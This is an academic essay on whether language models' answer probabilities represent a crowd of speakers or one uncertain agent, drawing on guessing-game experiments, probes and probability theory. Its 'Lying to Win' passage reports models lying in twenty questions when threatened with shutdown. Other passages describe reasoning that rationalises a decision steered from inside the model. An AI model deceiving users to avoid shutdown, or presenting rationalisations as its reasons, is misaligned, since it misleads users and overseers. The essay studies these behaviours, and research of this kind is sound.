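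Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tried a version of this with JEV, the model that returns a probability for every answer option. They described a respondent who had already answered one question from an American survey and asked JEV for the probabilities of the respondent's answers to two more. JEV predicted the second answer and then the third given the second, and separately the third and then the second given the third. For each order, multiplying the probabilities gave a complete distribution over combinations of the two answers.

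The two orders produced different distributions in both cases tested. For questions about race relations, 11.9% of the probability would have to move between combinations to make the distributions match. For questions about credit-card debt and car loans, the figure was 8.8%. JEV's probabilities varied slightly between requests, but the differences were still at least 8.6% and 6.5% when its other responses were used.

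A real population has only one distribution of recorded answers, so JEV's predictions can't all be right. On the race questions, at least one of the two distributions must be 6% or more away from the survey's. Both were much further away, at 30.7% and 24.2%. Wu and Xiao also had JEV predict each answer without using the other. The order then made no difference, but the error was still 23.1%, so consistency between orders doesn't make a simulation accurate.

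These results are evidence against the idea that JEV's probabilities describe one coherent crowd of speakers, but they don't show that the probabilities come from a single agent. Wu and Xiao note that we can't use even the survey records to separate differences between people from wavering by the same person, because each person answered each question only once.

### People are sensitive to order too

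Another possible explanation for order dependence in a chatbot that reads its earlier answers is that it imitates people, whose answers also depend on the order of the questions. Pilsung Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. 50% said yes for Clinton when the question about him came first, and 57% when it came after the one about Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second.

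A faithful simulation of these respondents would also change its answers with question order. Order dependence therefore rules out a crowd whose views are unaffected by order, but not a crowd of realistic people. The respondents were answering an opinion poll, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moral dilemmas. A more informative test would compare a model's order effects with the human effects for the same pair of questions.

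Human order effects follow a pattern that could help with this comparison. In the Gallup poll, 22.1% of respondents gave different answers about the two men in one order and 22.5% did in the other, even though changing the order moved the individual ratings by up to eight percentage points. Earlier researchers found in 72 datasets that the share of mismatched answers stays about the same when the question order changes. They called this pattern QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because they derived it from a model of judgement that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory.

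A simulated crowd that breaks this equality imitates human respondents poorly. But Kang proves that a simple rule for repeating answers also satisfies it exactly. Suppose an agent answers "permissible" 70% of the time to one dilemma and 50% of the time to another, but half the time it just repeats its first answer on the second dilemma. Whichever dilemma comes second is then judged "permissible" 60% of the time, and the two answers differ on 25% of sheets in either order. One agent that sometimes repeats its first answer can therefore reproduce the human pattern.

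Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on Qwen3-4B, and 13 pairs broke the equality. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the model's answers had a probability above 99%. In four of the 13 pairs with lettered options, the result also depended on which option had the letter A. Kang therefore doesn't treat the failures as evidence of any particular way of answering. The same problem could affect other models. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o survey questions 50 times under an assigned persona, 57% of the combinations of persona and question produced the same answer every time. To learn anything about moral verdicts from order effects, a researcher would need dilemmas on which the model's answers vary.

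## Whether a speaker is chosen before the first answer

On the drawn-speaker reading of the many-speakers account, one speaker is picked at random before the model's first answer. The narrowing reading requires no such early choice, because each answer shifts a weighting over speakers. Researchers have looked for an early choice using secrets simpler than a moral outlook, such as an object or a number.

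### Secrets in guessing games

Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, asking it to think of an object and then trying to identify the object with yes-or-no questions. After several questions the user gives up, and the chatbot names a teapot, which fits all its answers. The user regenerates that reply, and now the chatbot names a lampshade, which fits them just as well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had chosen an object at the start. They think it does not choose the character it plays at the start either.

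They describe this effect without measuring it. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) tracked replies in a harder game, Bulls and Cows. One player picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode while a program listed the numbers that still fitted all of ChatGPT's replies.

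In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game, its first six replies left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the researchers guessed that number, ChatGPT said two digits were right. When the researchers gave up and asked for the number, in four games ChatGPT named one that contradicted its own replies, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten.

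### Where chance enters

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the text so far determines the network's internal state. That state determines the scores for the next token, and chance enters only when the sampler draws a token. Servers store intermediate results to save time, but as Kocakir and Ugurdag point out, these also depend only on the text and the weights. If two runs contain identical text, the network is in the same state in both, apart from rounding differences in the hardware, so one run cannot contain a strict speaker while the other contains a lenient one.

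The network never receives the seed that generates the sampler's random numbers. Even if the program sets that seed in advance, so that the outcome of the whole run is already fixed, a seed that will lead to "wrong" has no effect on the network until the sampler draws a different token than it would have with another seed.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. In a second version, the prompt stated that the model's secret choice was option 8, and the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability,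 which shows that the models could retain a choice once they had one.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. One example is in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026). They told models to pick one of ten numbers or objects, and after each question they asked a separate copy of the conversation which one the model had picked. GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects. They concluded that the model's hidden choice was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed and almost none when the prompt stated one, so the model probably hadn't made a choice at the start.

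A choice also became stable once the sampler had drawn it and added it to the text. The models' later preferences followed it about 99% of the time, and so did their explanations of why they had chosen it. If a chatbot asked for moral advice answers "wrong" without reasoning first, the reasons it later gives may fit the verdict well even though they played no part in producing it.

### Probabilities that should add up to one

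*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden choices using only the models' answers. The researchers asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They wrote the model's reply themselves, saying that it had thought of one. They then asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 separate trials for each of the ten questions.

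An honest player with a number in mind says "yes" only when asked about that number. If the player picks the number $x$ before hearing the question, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x = i) = 1.$$

The player may prefer some numbers to others. If they pick 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the other 40%, the total is still 1.

| Total of the "yes" frequencies | Models |
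|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | GPT-4o mini, the May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 0.2 to 0.65 | o3-mini (0.205), Llama 3.1 70B (0.465), DeepSeek-R1 (0.640) |
| 0.98 to 1.2 | Llama 3.1 8B (0.980), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085), Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) |

Most of the models said "no" to almost every number. "No" is the more likely answer to any one of the ten guesses, but an honest player has to say "yes" to one of them.

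The three totals near 1 don't show that those models had picked a number. The August version of GPT-4o had a total of 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and 0.08 with a range of 1 to 20, so its total near 1 for ten numbers was partly luck. Even a total of exactly 1 for every range wouldn't show that a model had picked a number. A model that never picks one could still say "yes" to each of ten numbers 10% of the time, matching the odds that a guess is right, and its total would also be 1.

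Huang and colleagues also had two models play a longer game. The model supposedly had one of 60 objects in mind and answered up to 250 comparisons, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. The model failed when no object on the list fitted all its answers. GPT-4o mini failed in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o failed in 173 of 200, after about 75.

These failures are weaker evidence than they look. When the researchers told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have chosen, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games, compared with 86.5% when it wasn't told. Also giving it the correct rankings of the objects only reduced this to 72.5%. A model with a definite object can evidently contradict itself over a long game, as a person with settled moral principles can apply them inconsistently to a long list of dilemmas.

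### Copying a conversation

A researcher can copy a conversation with a language model and ask a different final question in each copy, such as "Is it 7?" in one and "Is it 3?" in another. The copies are identical up to that question, so if the model had already chosen a secret number, it should be the same in every copy. A researcher can't do this with a person, because the first question can't be undone.

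In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) used this method with four open models that hosted a word-guessing game. After four turns, they asked the model to reveal its word in one copy of the conversation. In the other copies, they asked whether each of five candidates was the word. All five fitted the letters so far, and one was the revealed word. To pass, a model had to confirm the revealed word and reject the rest. Models that could see only the public conversation passed in 2 to 12% of games.

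They also prove that such a model can't both leave more than one secret possible and answer from one fixed secret. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cable" and "table", and the player guesses the letter C. The host must say "yes" if its word is "cable" and "no" if its word is "table". But the model's answer depends only on the public text, which is the same in both cases, so its chance of saying "yes" is the same whichever word is supposed to be its own.

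A player that has chosen an object can still fail the copy test by lying. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) told three models to select an object for twenty questions, then asked about a different object in each copy of the conversation. When threatened with shutdown if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every remaining object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 27%. GPT-4o never did. Without the threat, the other two models did so in at most 1.3% of games, and only when the prompt defined what counted as losing. The models had to write down their selected object on every turn, so they had a recorded choice to deny. Without that record, the same denials could have come from a model that had never chosen an object.

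### Asking the copies about a moral outlook

A moral version of the test could begin with the son who wants to help his dying mother end her life. After the model answers "permissible", the researcher copies the conversation many times and asks in each copy which ethical theory the speaker holds. If one speaker with a settled theory gave the verdict, all the copies should name that theory.

Suppose instead that the model has only a weighting over two types of speaker, and that one answer of "permissible" has raised the weight on the more approving type to 0.92, as in the earlier example of narrowing. About 92% of the copies should then describe that type's outlook and about 8% the other's, although all the copies continue the same conversation.

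The researcher should repeat this for many conversations with identical visible text. If the model does no hidden reasoning, every conversation must produce the same 92–8 split, give or take sampling error. If it does hidden reasoning and keeps that text, the conversations may differ. Copies of one conversation might always describe someone who judges acts by their results, while copies of another might always describe someone who follows strict rules. This would be good evidence that something had fixed an outlook before the visible answer.

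A theory works less well than a number as the hidden item in this test, though, because people can be sure that an act is wrong without holding any theory, and a model asked for one may produce a theory that had no influence on its verdict. It would be better to end with a new dilemma for which the two outlooks imply different verdicts. The researcher should also run a control in which the prompt states the speaker's outlook, as Shkolnikov did with option 8. If the copies still give different verdicts, the test can't detect a settled outlook in that model.

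### When the model reasons before it answers

The argument from architecture has an important exception. Many chatbots now write hidden reasoning before they reply. The sampler draws this text token by token too, so two runs that look identical to the user can have different hidden reasoning. One might begin with the claim that the mother's suffering matters most, and the other with the claim that nobody may take a life. Everything the model writes afterwards can depend on that opening.

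Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue. Baldelli and colleagues tested this. Models that kept all their hidden reasoning from one turn to the next passed the word-game test in 82 to 98% of games. In a second game, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness, they passed in 16 to 82%. Even with somewhere to keep a secret, a model still has to write it there and use it.

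In Huang and colleagues' number game, the researchers wrote the reply that claimed to have a number, so reasoning models could begin reasoning only after they received the question. The models' low totals don't show what would have happened if they had first picked a number in their hidden text.

Whether an early stance can last depends on the service. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, many services delete hidden reasoning after each reply, while newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers keep it. If the service deletes the reasoning, a stance from the first reply can affect the second only through the visible text. Deletion makes no difference if the researcher puts all the dilemmas in one message, because the same reasoning can precede every answer. Two studies with the same dilemmas could therefore get different correlations if only one asked for all the answers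 in a single reply.

### When a model settles on its answer

If a stance forms in the hidden reasoning, it might form in the first sentence or just before the verdict. Several studies have examined when a model's answer becomes fixed, though mostly on questions outside ethics.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a tool, such as a search function. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the decision from a model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning. The probe was very accurate, and its early predictions matched those from the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. When the researchers pushed the internal state towards the opposite decision, the model switched in up to 79% of cases, and its reasoning often rationalised the new decision.

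Before the first reasoning token, the network is in the same state in every run of a given prompt, so the probe can detect only differences between prompts. Its result is therefore not evidence of a speaker chosen in advance. In the running example, the probe might detect that the model leans towards "permissible", perhaps even by 70 to 30, but it could not predict which runs would end in "wrong".

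Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, followed one small model, Qwen3-4B, through simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. At each token, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible verdicts,

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

The model counted as committed once it gave its eventual answer at least 88% of the probability shared between the two answers and never switched back. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared in the text. The model also committed early to some wrong answers, so the measure tracks which answer it will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

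However, they always had the model write its most likely next token, so each prompt could lead to only one text. The result shows that a preference can settle before the model states it, but not that different runs settle on different answers at that point. To learn about the 70–30 split, a researcher would have to take the same measurement on many sampled runs of one dilemma.

The timing also varies with the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that researchers could often read the final answer from a model's internal state near the start of its reasoning on easier questions, but only later on harder ones. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe did little better than the text alone for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, but was almost perfect at the end. A contested dilemma may be more like a hard question than an easy one, in which case the answer would still be unsettled halfway through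 many runs.

The most useful method for finding a random choice is to cut a reasoning text at many points and have the model finish it again from each point. *Thought Branches* (2025) recommends this kind of resampling because a single reasoning text is only one of many the model could have written. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) and *Forking Fast* (2026) found that the mix of final answers tends to stay stable for long stretches and then change suddenly, sometimes after a single token.

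In the running example, the share of "permissible" verdicts would start at 70% and end at either 100% or 0%. If it jumped to one of these near the start, and the same jump also settled the verdicts on the later dilemmas, the run would have acquired something much like a speaker. If the jump settled only the first dilemma, the model would have reached a verdict on just that case. Even a jump that settled all the verdicts could come from one uncertain agent deciding which theory to act on.

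The little evidence on moral reasoning suggests that models seldom stick to one ethical framework. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), models reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps. They switched frameworks in 55% to 58% of the moves between steps, and only 16% to 18% of the reasoning texts kept the same framework throughout. But the instructions for the third step told the model to consider several perspectives, which encourages switching. Some runs also seem to have had a lasting outlook, since only about 8% of the texts would have kept one framework if switches had occurred independently at the observed rate.

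### A weighting without a draw

For a model that answers without hidden reasoning, the drawn-speaker reading is false if we take it literally. The narrowing reading survives, because a model can behave as if it had drawn a speaker without ever drawing one. If each speaker $s$ answers independently on each dilemma, then

$$\sum_s P(s) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(a_j \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left[ \sum_s P(s \mid a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})\, P(a_j \mid s) \right].$$

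The left side describes drawing a speaker first and having that speaker give every answer. The right side describes drawing each answer from the current blend of speakers and then updating the weights. The two sides are equal for every answer sheet. Suppose there are two firm types of speaker, an approving type with weight 0.7 and a disapproving type with weight 0.3. The model's first answer is "permissible" with probability 0.7. After that answer, all the weight moves to the approving type, so the next answer is certain to be "permissible" too. Two approvals therefore have a probability of 0.7, the same as if a speaker had been drawn at the start.

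Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated the same equivalence in Bulls and Cows. One host fixed a number before the game. The other chose each reply at random, weighting it by how many of the numbers still consistent with its earlier replies would produce it. In 300 games against each host, the guesser averaged 5.92 guesses against either one. ChatGPT did far worse than the second host, contradicting itself in every game. Real models may therefore only approximate the narrowing reading, although keeping a few moral verdicts consistent is much easier than tracking thousands of possible numbers.

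The same argument rules out one version of the one-agent account, in which the agent silently picks a theory at the start of each run and applies it to every dilemma. Without hidden text, this is as impossible as silently choosing a speaker. Lasting uncertainty is still possible, because the network could compute a credence of 0.7 from its fixed weights and the prompt. That credence would then be the same in every run before the first answer.

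## Whether any behavioural data could settle the matter

A researcher cannot tell a set of weights on possible speakers from one agent's credence just by asking about more dilemmas or by asking follow-up questions that depend on the earlier answers. Every possible pattern of answers fits both a crowd of completely sure speakers and one agent that remembers its own answers.

### Two descriptions of any set of answer sheets

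Suppose a researcher puts $n$ yes-or-no dilemmas to a model in one context. There are $2^n$ possible answer sheets, and the model produces each of them with some probability. To describe the results as a crowd, invent one speaker for every sheet, have that speaker always give exactly those answers, and weight the speakers by the probabilities of their sheets. To describe the same results as one agent, use the chain rule of probability:

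$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n) = P(a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1) \cdots P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

The agent draws each answer with the matching probability on the right, taking its earlier answers into account. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sheet, so the agent produces each sheet as often as the crowd does.

The agent that copied its first answer half the time, when asked about the son and then the nurse, gives a small example.

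| Son's act | Nurse's act | Weight of the sure speaker | One agent's two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | Permissible | 0.595 | 0.7 × 0.85 |
| Permissible | Wrong | 0.105 | 0.7 × 0.15 |
| Wrong | Permissible | 0.105 | 0.3 × 0.35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.195 | 0.3 × 0.65 |

We can calculate the agent's probabilities from the speakers' weights. Speakers who approve of the son's act have a total weight of 0.595 + 0.105 = 0.7, and 0.595/0.7 = 85% of them also approve of the nurse's act. Of the speakers who condemn the son's act, 0.105/0.3 = 35% approve of the nurse's. Multiplying the agent's probabilities gives the speakers' weights again.

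Neither description is simpler. For $n$ dilemmas, the crowd has $2^n - 1$ free weights, because the weights must add up to 1. The agent needs one probability for its first answer, two for its second, four for its third and so on, for a total that is also $2^n - 1$. With ten dilemmas, each description has 1,023 free numbers, so a criterion such as the BIC would score them equally.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

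A researcher can also choose each question based on the earlier answers. If the model approves of the son's act, the next question might be about the nurse. If it condemns the act, the next might be whether the mother may refuse treatment. A sure speaker then needs a plan, with an answer ready for every question that could come up. Three questions could come up, each with two possible answers, so there are eight plans.

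Game theorists call such a plan a pure strategy. A player who picks a plan at random before the game starts is using a mixed strategy, and one who randomises separately at each decision is using a behaviour strategy. In 1953, Harold Kuhn proved that the choice between mixed and behaviour strategies makes no difference if the player has perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they knew and did at earlier moves. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) states the full result, which is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point in the game with the same probability. Converting a behaviour strategy into a mixed one requires only that the player never faces what looks like the same decision twice in one game.

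Suppose the agent approves of the son's act with probability 0.7. If it is then asked about the nurse's act, it approves with probability 0.85, and if it is asked about refusing treatment instead, it approves with probability 0.6. The plan to answer "permissible" to all three has a weight of 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.357. The plan that differs only on refusing treatment has a weight of 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.238. These add up to 0.595, the familiar probability of approving of both the son's act and the nurse's. A conversation with a language model meets both of the theorem's conditions as long as the whole text stays in the context, because the model can read everything it has written, and the text grows with every answer, so no decision comes up twice.

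The plans are strange to attribute to people, since each one contains a verdict on every question anybody might raise. Foo and Schipper study games in which players can't conceive of some moves in advance. They point out that mixed strategies are less compelling there, because a player can't choose among plans she can't yet imagine. But they prove that each mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, given perfect recall and a condition that prevents players from making up false past events.

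Kuhn's theorem is about one run through a game, so it doesn't cover copies of a conversation. If the model approves of the son's act and the researcher then makes two copies of the conversation and asks about the nurse in each, a speaker with a plan would give the same answer in both, while an agent that draws each answer when asked would give different answers in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of pairs. So behaviour can show whether the model had a plan, and we already know that a model without hidden reasoning did not.

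But the narrowing reading also predicts different answers in the copies, so copying can't separate it from the one-agent account. Suppose a researcher knew the probability of every answer after every possible text. Some set of weights on plans would still give exactly those probabilities, if we dropped the plans that contradict the text so far and drew the next answer from the rest. An agent with an unrestricted response rule could also produce the same probabilities. Even complete knowledge of how a model behaves therefore couldn't decide between the two accounts.

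### A common cause for any set of answers

Philosophers of science reached a similar result by asking when a hidden cause can explain a correlation. Fever and headaches, for example, often occur together, and we look for a disease that causes both rather than assume that one causes the other. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, require the events to be independent once we know the value of the hidden cause, a condition that latent class analysis calls local independence. They prove that such a cause exists for a set of yes-or-no variables if and only if the variables have a joint probability distribution.

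If a hidden cause makes the variables independent, averaging over its values gives a joint distribution. To prove the converse, Suppes and Zanotti define a variable with a different value for every combination of answers. Once we know its value, we know all the answers, so no correlation is left to explain. This variable serves the same purpose as the list of sure speakers, one for each sheet. Suppes and Zanotti call it artificial and say this severely limits its scientific interest. We should say the same of a crowd we constructed to match the data.

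A researcher who asks every dilemma in the same context has a joint distribution automatically, namely the frequencies of the sheets, so a crowd always fits. This can change if the researcher asks only two dilemmas per context. For three dilemmas that each split evenly, Suppes and Zanotti show that a joint distribution exists only if the three correlations satisfy

$$-1 \leq r_{12} + r_{23} + r_{13} \leq 1 + 2\min(r_{12}, r_{23}, r_{13}).$$

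Suppose a model tends to balance its verdicts, and its two answers differ in 75% of contexts whichever pair of dilemmas it gets. Each correlation is then −0.5, and the three add up to −1.5, which is below the limit. No crowd of speakers with fixed views could produce this result. Anyone who gives one of two answers to each of three questions must give the same answer at least twice, so each speaker's answers can differ on at most two of the three pairs, and the average rate of differing answers can't exceed 67%. A single agent could reach 75% by giving the opposite of its first answer three times out of four.

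The result would rule out a crowd of any size whose members keep the same views regardless of what else is in the context, but not one whose members are influenced by the previous question, as the respondents in the Clinton and Gore poll were.

### What limits on the accounts can achieve

The general equivalence between the crowd and the agent depends on letting the crowd contain any speakers and the agent follow any response rule. If we limit either one, the data can count against it.

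One option is to limit how many types of speaker the crowd can contain. With ten yes-or-no dilemmas, a crowd of two types has 21 adjustable numbers, one for the share of speakers who belong to the first type and ten answer probabilities for each type. It has to match 1,023 independent frequencies, and for most possible data it could not.

Another option is to require that the speakers follow moral theories we recognise. Suppose one type of speaker judges acts by their results, another follows strict rules, and we choose ten dilemmas on which the two theories disagree. If each speaker departs from their theory on 5% of the answers, about 91% of the sheets should match one theory or the other with at most one exception. An agent that chose a theory afresh for every dilemma, following the first with probability 0.7, would produce such a sheet only 15% of the time. A few dozen sheets would be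 enough to tell these hypotheses apart.

But an agent that settled on one theory in its written reasoning and applied it to all ten dilemmas would do as well as the crowd. The test also works only if the researcher has correctly worked out what each theory implies. And it may be too strict, since hardly anyone follows a textbook theory. Xiao and colleagues found that even assigning a political ideology to personas hardly affected their moral ratings. If the speakers in a model are that loosely organised, the test could fail to find theorists even when the model contains many speakers.

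Stating a response rule similarly limits what behaviour the one-agent account can explain. For instance, an agent that maximises expected value has to choose a compromise that is good enough, so the hedging test can provide evidence against the account.

### Different people or one unsteady person

Economists have worked out such limits more fully than anyone has for language models. Si starts from a case much like the running example. People choose option A over option B 60% of the time, either because each person wavers or because people with firm preferences disagree with each other.

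The confusion becomes serious when researchers compare several options. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These results would be puzzling if they were one person's choices, because someone who prefers KitKat to M&M's and M&M's to fruit snacks should choose KitKat over fruit snacks more than 84% of the time. An economist might conclude that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit.

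Si shows that four groups of completely decided people would produce the same figures.

| Share of people | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Nobody in this population finds any comparison difficult. Most people who like chocolate prefer KitKat, and a large minority prefer fruit.

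Some patterns of choice distinguish the two explanations. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. One person who ranks the options A, B, C could choose this way if they found A and C hard to compare. A crowd with firm rankings could not, because at least 80% of its members would have to prefer both A to B and B to C, and all of those members would prefer A to C. Si proves that crowds of less decided people can't produce this pattern either, as long as each person's choices depend only on how much they value the options.

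Suppose A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A two-thirds of the time. Three equal groups with the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B produce this cycle, even though each group is consistent. A single person whose more frequent choice in each pair always follows one ranking can't produce it.

These tests suit language models because they don't need two answers from the same speaker. A researcher could take three acts, such as breaking a promise, lying to a friend and reading someone's diary, and ask the model in fresh samples which act in each pair is worse. A cycle would count against one agent with a single ranking, and the 90–90–60 pattern would count against a crowd of speakers with firm rankings. An agent that was undecided between three rankings and used one at random each time could still produce the cycle, so the test applies only to some kinds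 of uncertainty.

In Si's two applications, to the snack choices and to judgments of how similar images look, differences between people accounted for more of the real data than difficulty of comparison did, but for less of a set of randomly generated data. Their success therefore wasn't due to greater flexibility. Neither application was about moral choices, and participants in experiments really are different people, so we can't infer from this result which explanation to expect for a model.

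*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, by Echenique and Tserenjigmid, states that no test is possible without restrictions on where the randomness comes from. The Allais paradox is a well-known puzzle about risk. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers a sure payment to a gamble should keep that preference if we cut both chances of winning in the same proportion, but many people switch to the gamble.

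A moral version shows how the source of the randomness matters. Suppose that in 70% of fresh samples, a model prefers saving one person for certain to a 60% chance of saving two. The researcher then divides both chances by four, so the choice is between a 25% chance of saving one and a 15% chance of saving two. A crowd of firm maximisers would still split 70–30, because none of them has a reason to switch. Under the formula we used for the hedging test, a single maximiser with noisy choices would move to about 55–45, because the difference in expected value is a quarter as large but the noise is the same size.

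Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a test that counts only changes in the majority choice. A noisy maximiser passes it, since 70% and 55% are both majorities. In 143 earlier experiments, this stricter test finds the puzzling switch in 41% and the opposite switch in 7%, whereas a survey of the same experiments had found evidence of the puzzling switch in 78%. The results differ because the researchers made different assumptions about noise, not because the choices differed. The stricter test would be wrong for our purposes, because it ignores the drop from 70% to 55%, which would distinguish the noisy agent from the crowd.

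The table brings together pairs of hypotheses that a researcher could separate.

| Many speakers | One agent | Data that would separate them | Assumption behind the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types with fixed answer probabilities | Copies its previous answer half the time | Sheets of four or more dilemmas | There are few types of speaker |
| Each follows one of two moral theories | Chooses a theory afresh for each dilemma | Share of sheets that closely match a theory | We know what the theories imply |
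| Views that other questions don't affect | Tends to balance its previous answer | Three dilemmas, asked two at a time | Real speakers would ignore the other question |
| Each has a firm ranking of acts | Has one ranking but finds some pairs hard to compare | Comparisons of three acts in fresh samples | The speakers' rankings are consistent |
| Firm maximisers of expected value | One maximiser with noisy choices | The same choice with all the chances reduced | The noise doesn't shrink with the stakes |
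| Each is sure of one theory | Weighs the theories by credence | A compromise that neither theory ranks first | The theories' scores are comparable |

A result in any row would rule out a particular crowd or a particular agent, but a defender could replace it with a more complicated one. That isn't unusual in science, though having to do it repeatedly weakens the defender's case. The case for either account therefore depends on how believable its limits are as well as on how well it fits the data.

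### The view that there is no further fact

Perhaps nothing is left to discover once we know how a model would answer every question. On this view, "many confident speakers" and "one uncertain agent" are two descriptions of the same probabilities, and asking which is true is like asking whether a temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

De Finetti's work gives this view a respectable basis in statistics. He thought of probability as a person's degree of belief about observable events, so the bag of coins in his theorem need not be read as a claim about hidden causes. In the 1974 preface to *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)* reproduces with comments, he calls the supposedly objective definitions of probability useless in themselves but good as "valid auxiliary devices" within a theory of personal belief. *Quantum and Classical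 Bayesian Agents* (2021) similarly describes the theorem as showing that someone who regards a sequence as exchangeable can act as if there were an unknown parameter without assuming that there is one.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe the two ways of writing a joint distribution that we have been comparing. One averages over a hidden parameter, and the other multiplies together a series of predictions, each based on the observations so far. In de Finetti's approach, they explain, a parameter is only a tool for getting from past observations to predictions. They also warn that the usual description of observations as coming from a randomly drawn distribution $F$ can misleadingly suggest that a true $F$ exists. Ye and Namkoong even call the hidden parameter "fictitious", since nobody ever observes it. Pólya's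 urn shows the appeal of this view, because we cannot tell from its results whether they came from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias or from a rule that makes each result more likely to recur.

Interpretationism, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended in different forms, leads to a similar conclusion about attitudes. On this view, to believe that it will rain is to behave in ways that others can best make sense of by attributing that belief to you, and there is no inner sentence for them to guess. Dennett thought that two interpretations could sometimes predict someone's behaviour equally well, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them correct. If that is right for people, it is hard to see why a language model's moral credence should be any more definite.

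The argument is strongest on practical grounds. Everything a user might want to know, such as whether a good argument would change the model's verdict, is a question about behaviour that researchers can answer directly. If every answer would be the same for a crowd as for a single agent, the user could not notice any difference between them.

### Systems that behave alike and work differently

A realist replies that the same behaviour can have different causes and that the causes are facts too. The philosopher Ned Block gave a famous example in 1981. Imagine a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and simply looks each one up. It would talk as well as an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies. (The list of sure speakers, one for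 each answer sheet, is a lookup table of much the same kind.)

De Finetti's approach can also accommodate hidden facts. Fortini and Petrone describe an urn with an unknown mixture of white and other balls. Someone drawing from it can use the same formula they would use if a lottery had chosen the mixture, although no lottery took place. Exchangeability describes how that person uses information, but Fortini and Petrone stress that the urn's contents are "given although unknown", and anyone could check them by opening the urn.

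We can also examine a language model's internal workings. Suppose one network keeps separate estimates of how likely each type of speaker is and blends their verdicts, while another adds up the reasons for and against the act. Both might approve in exactly 70% of samples, whatever the question. If a researcher disabled the part of the first network that represents strict speakers, the disapproving answers should disappear. The second network would have no corresponding part. The same further training could also change the two networks' answers differently, since training changes the internal quantities and not the answers directly. Questioning the networks before that training, however extensively, would not have revealed this difference in behaviour.

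An interpretationist could accept all this and still deny that it concerns belief. On that view, the two networks have the same attitudes despite their different machinery, just as two people with the same opinions may have different brains. But the many-speakers account is partly a claim about machinery, because its defenders say that a model predicts text by inferring who is speaking. Evidence from inside the model bears on that claim even if interpretationists are right about attitudes.

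### What researchers have found inside

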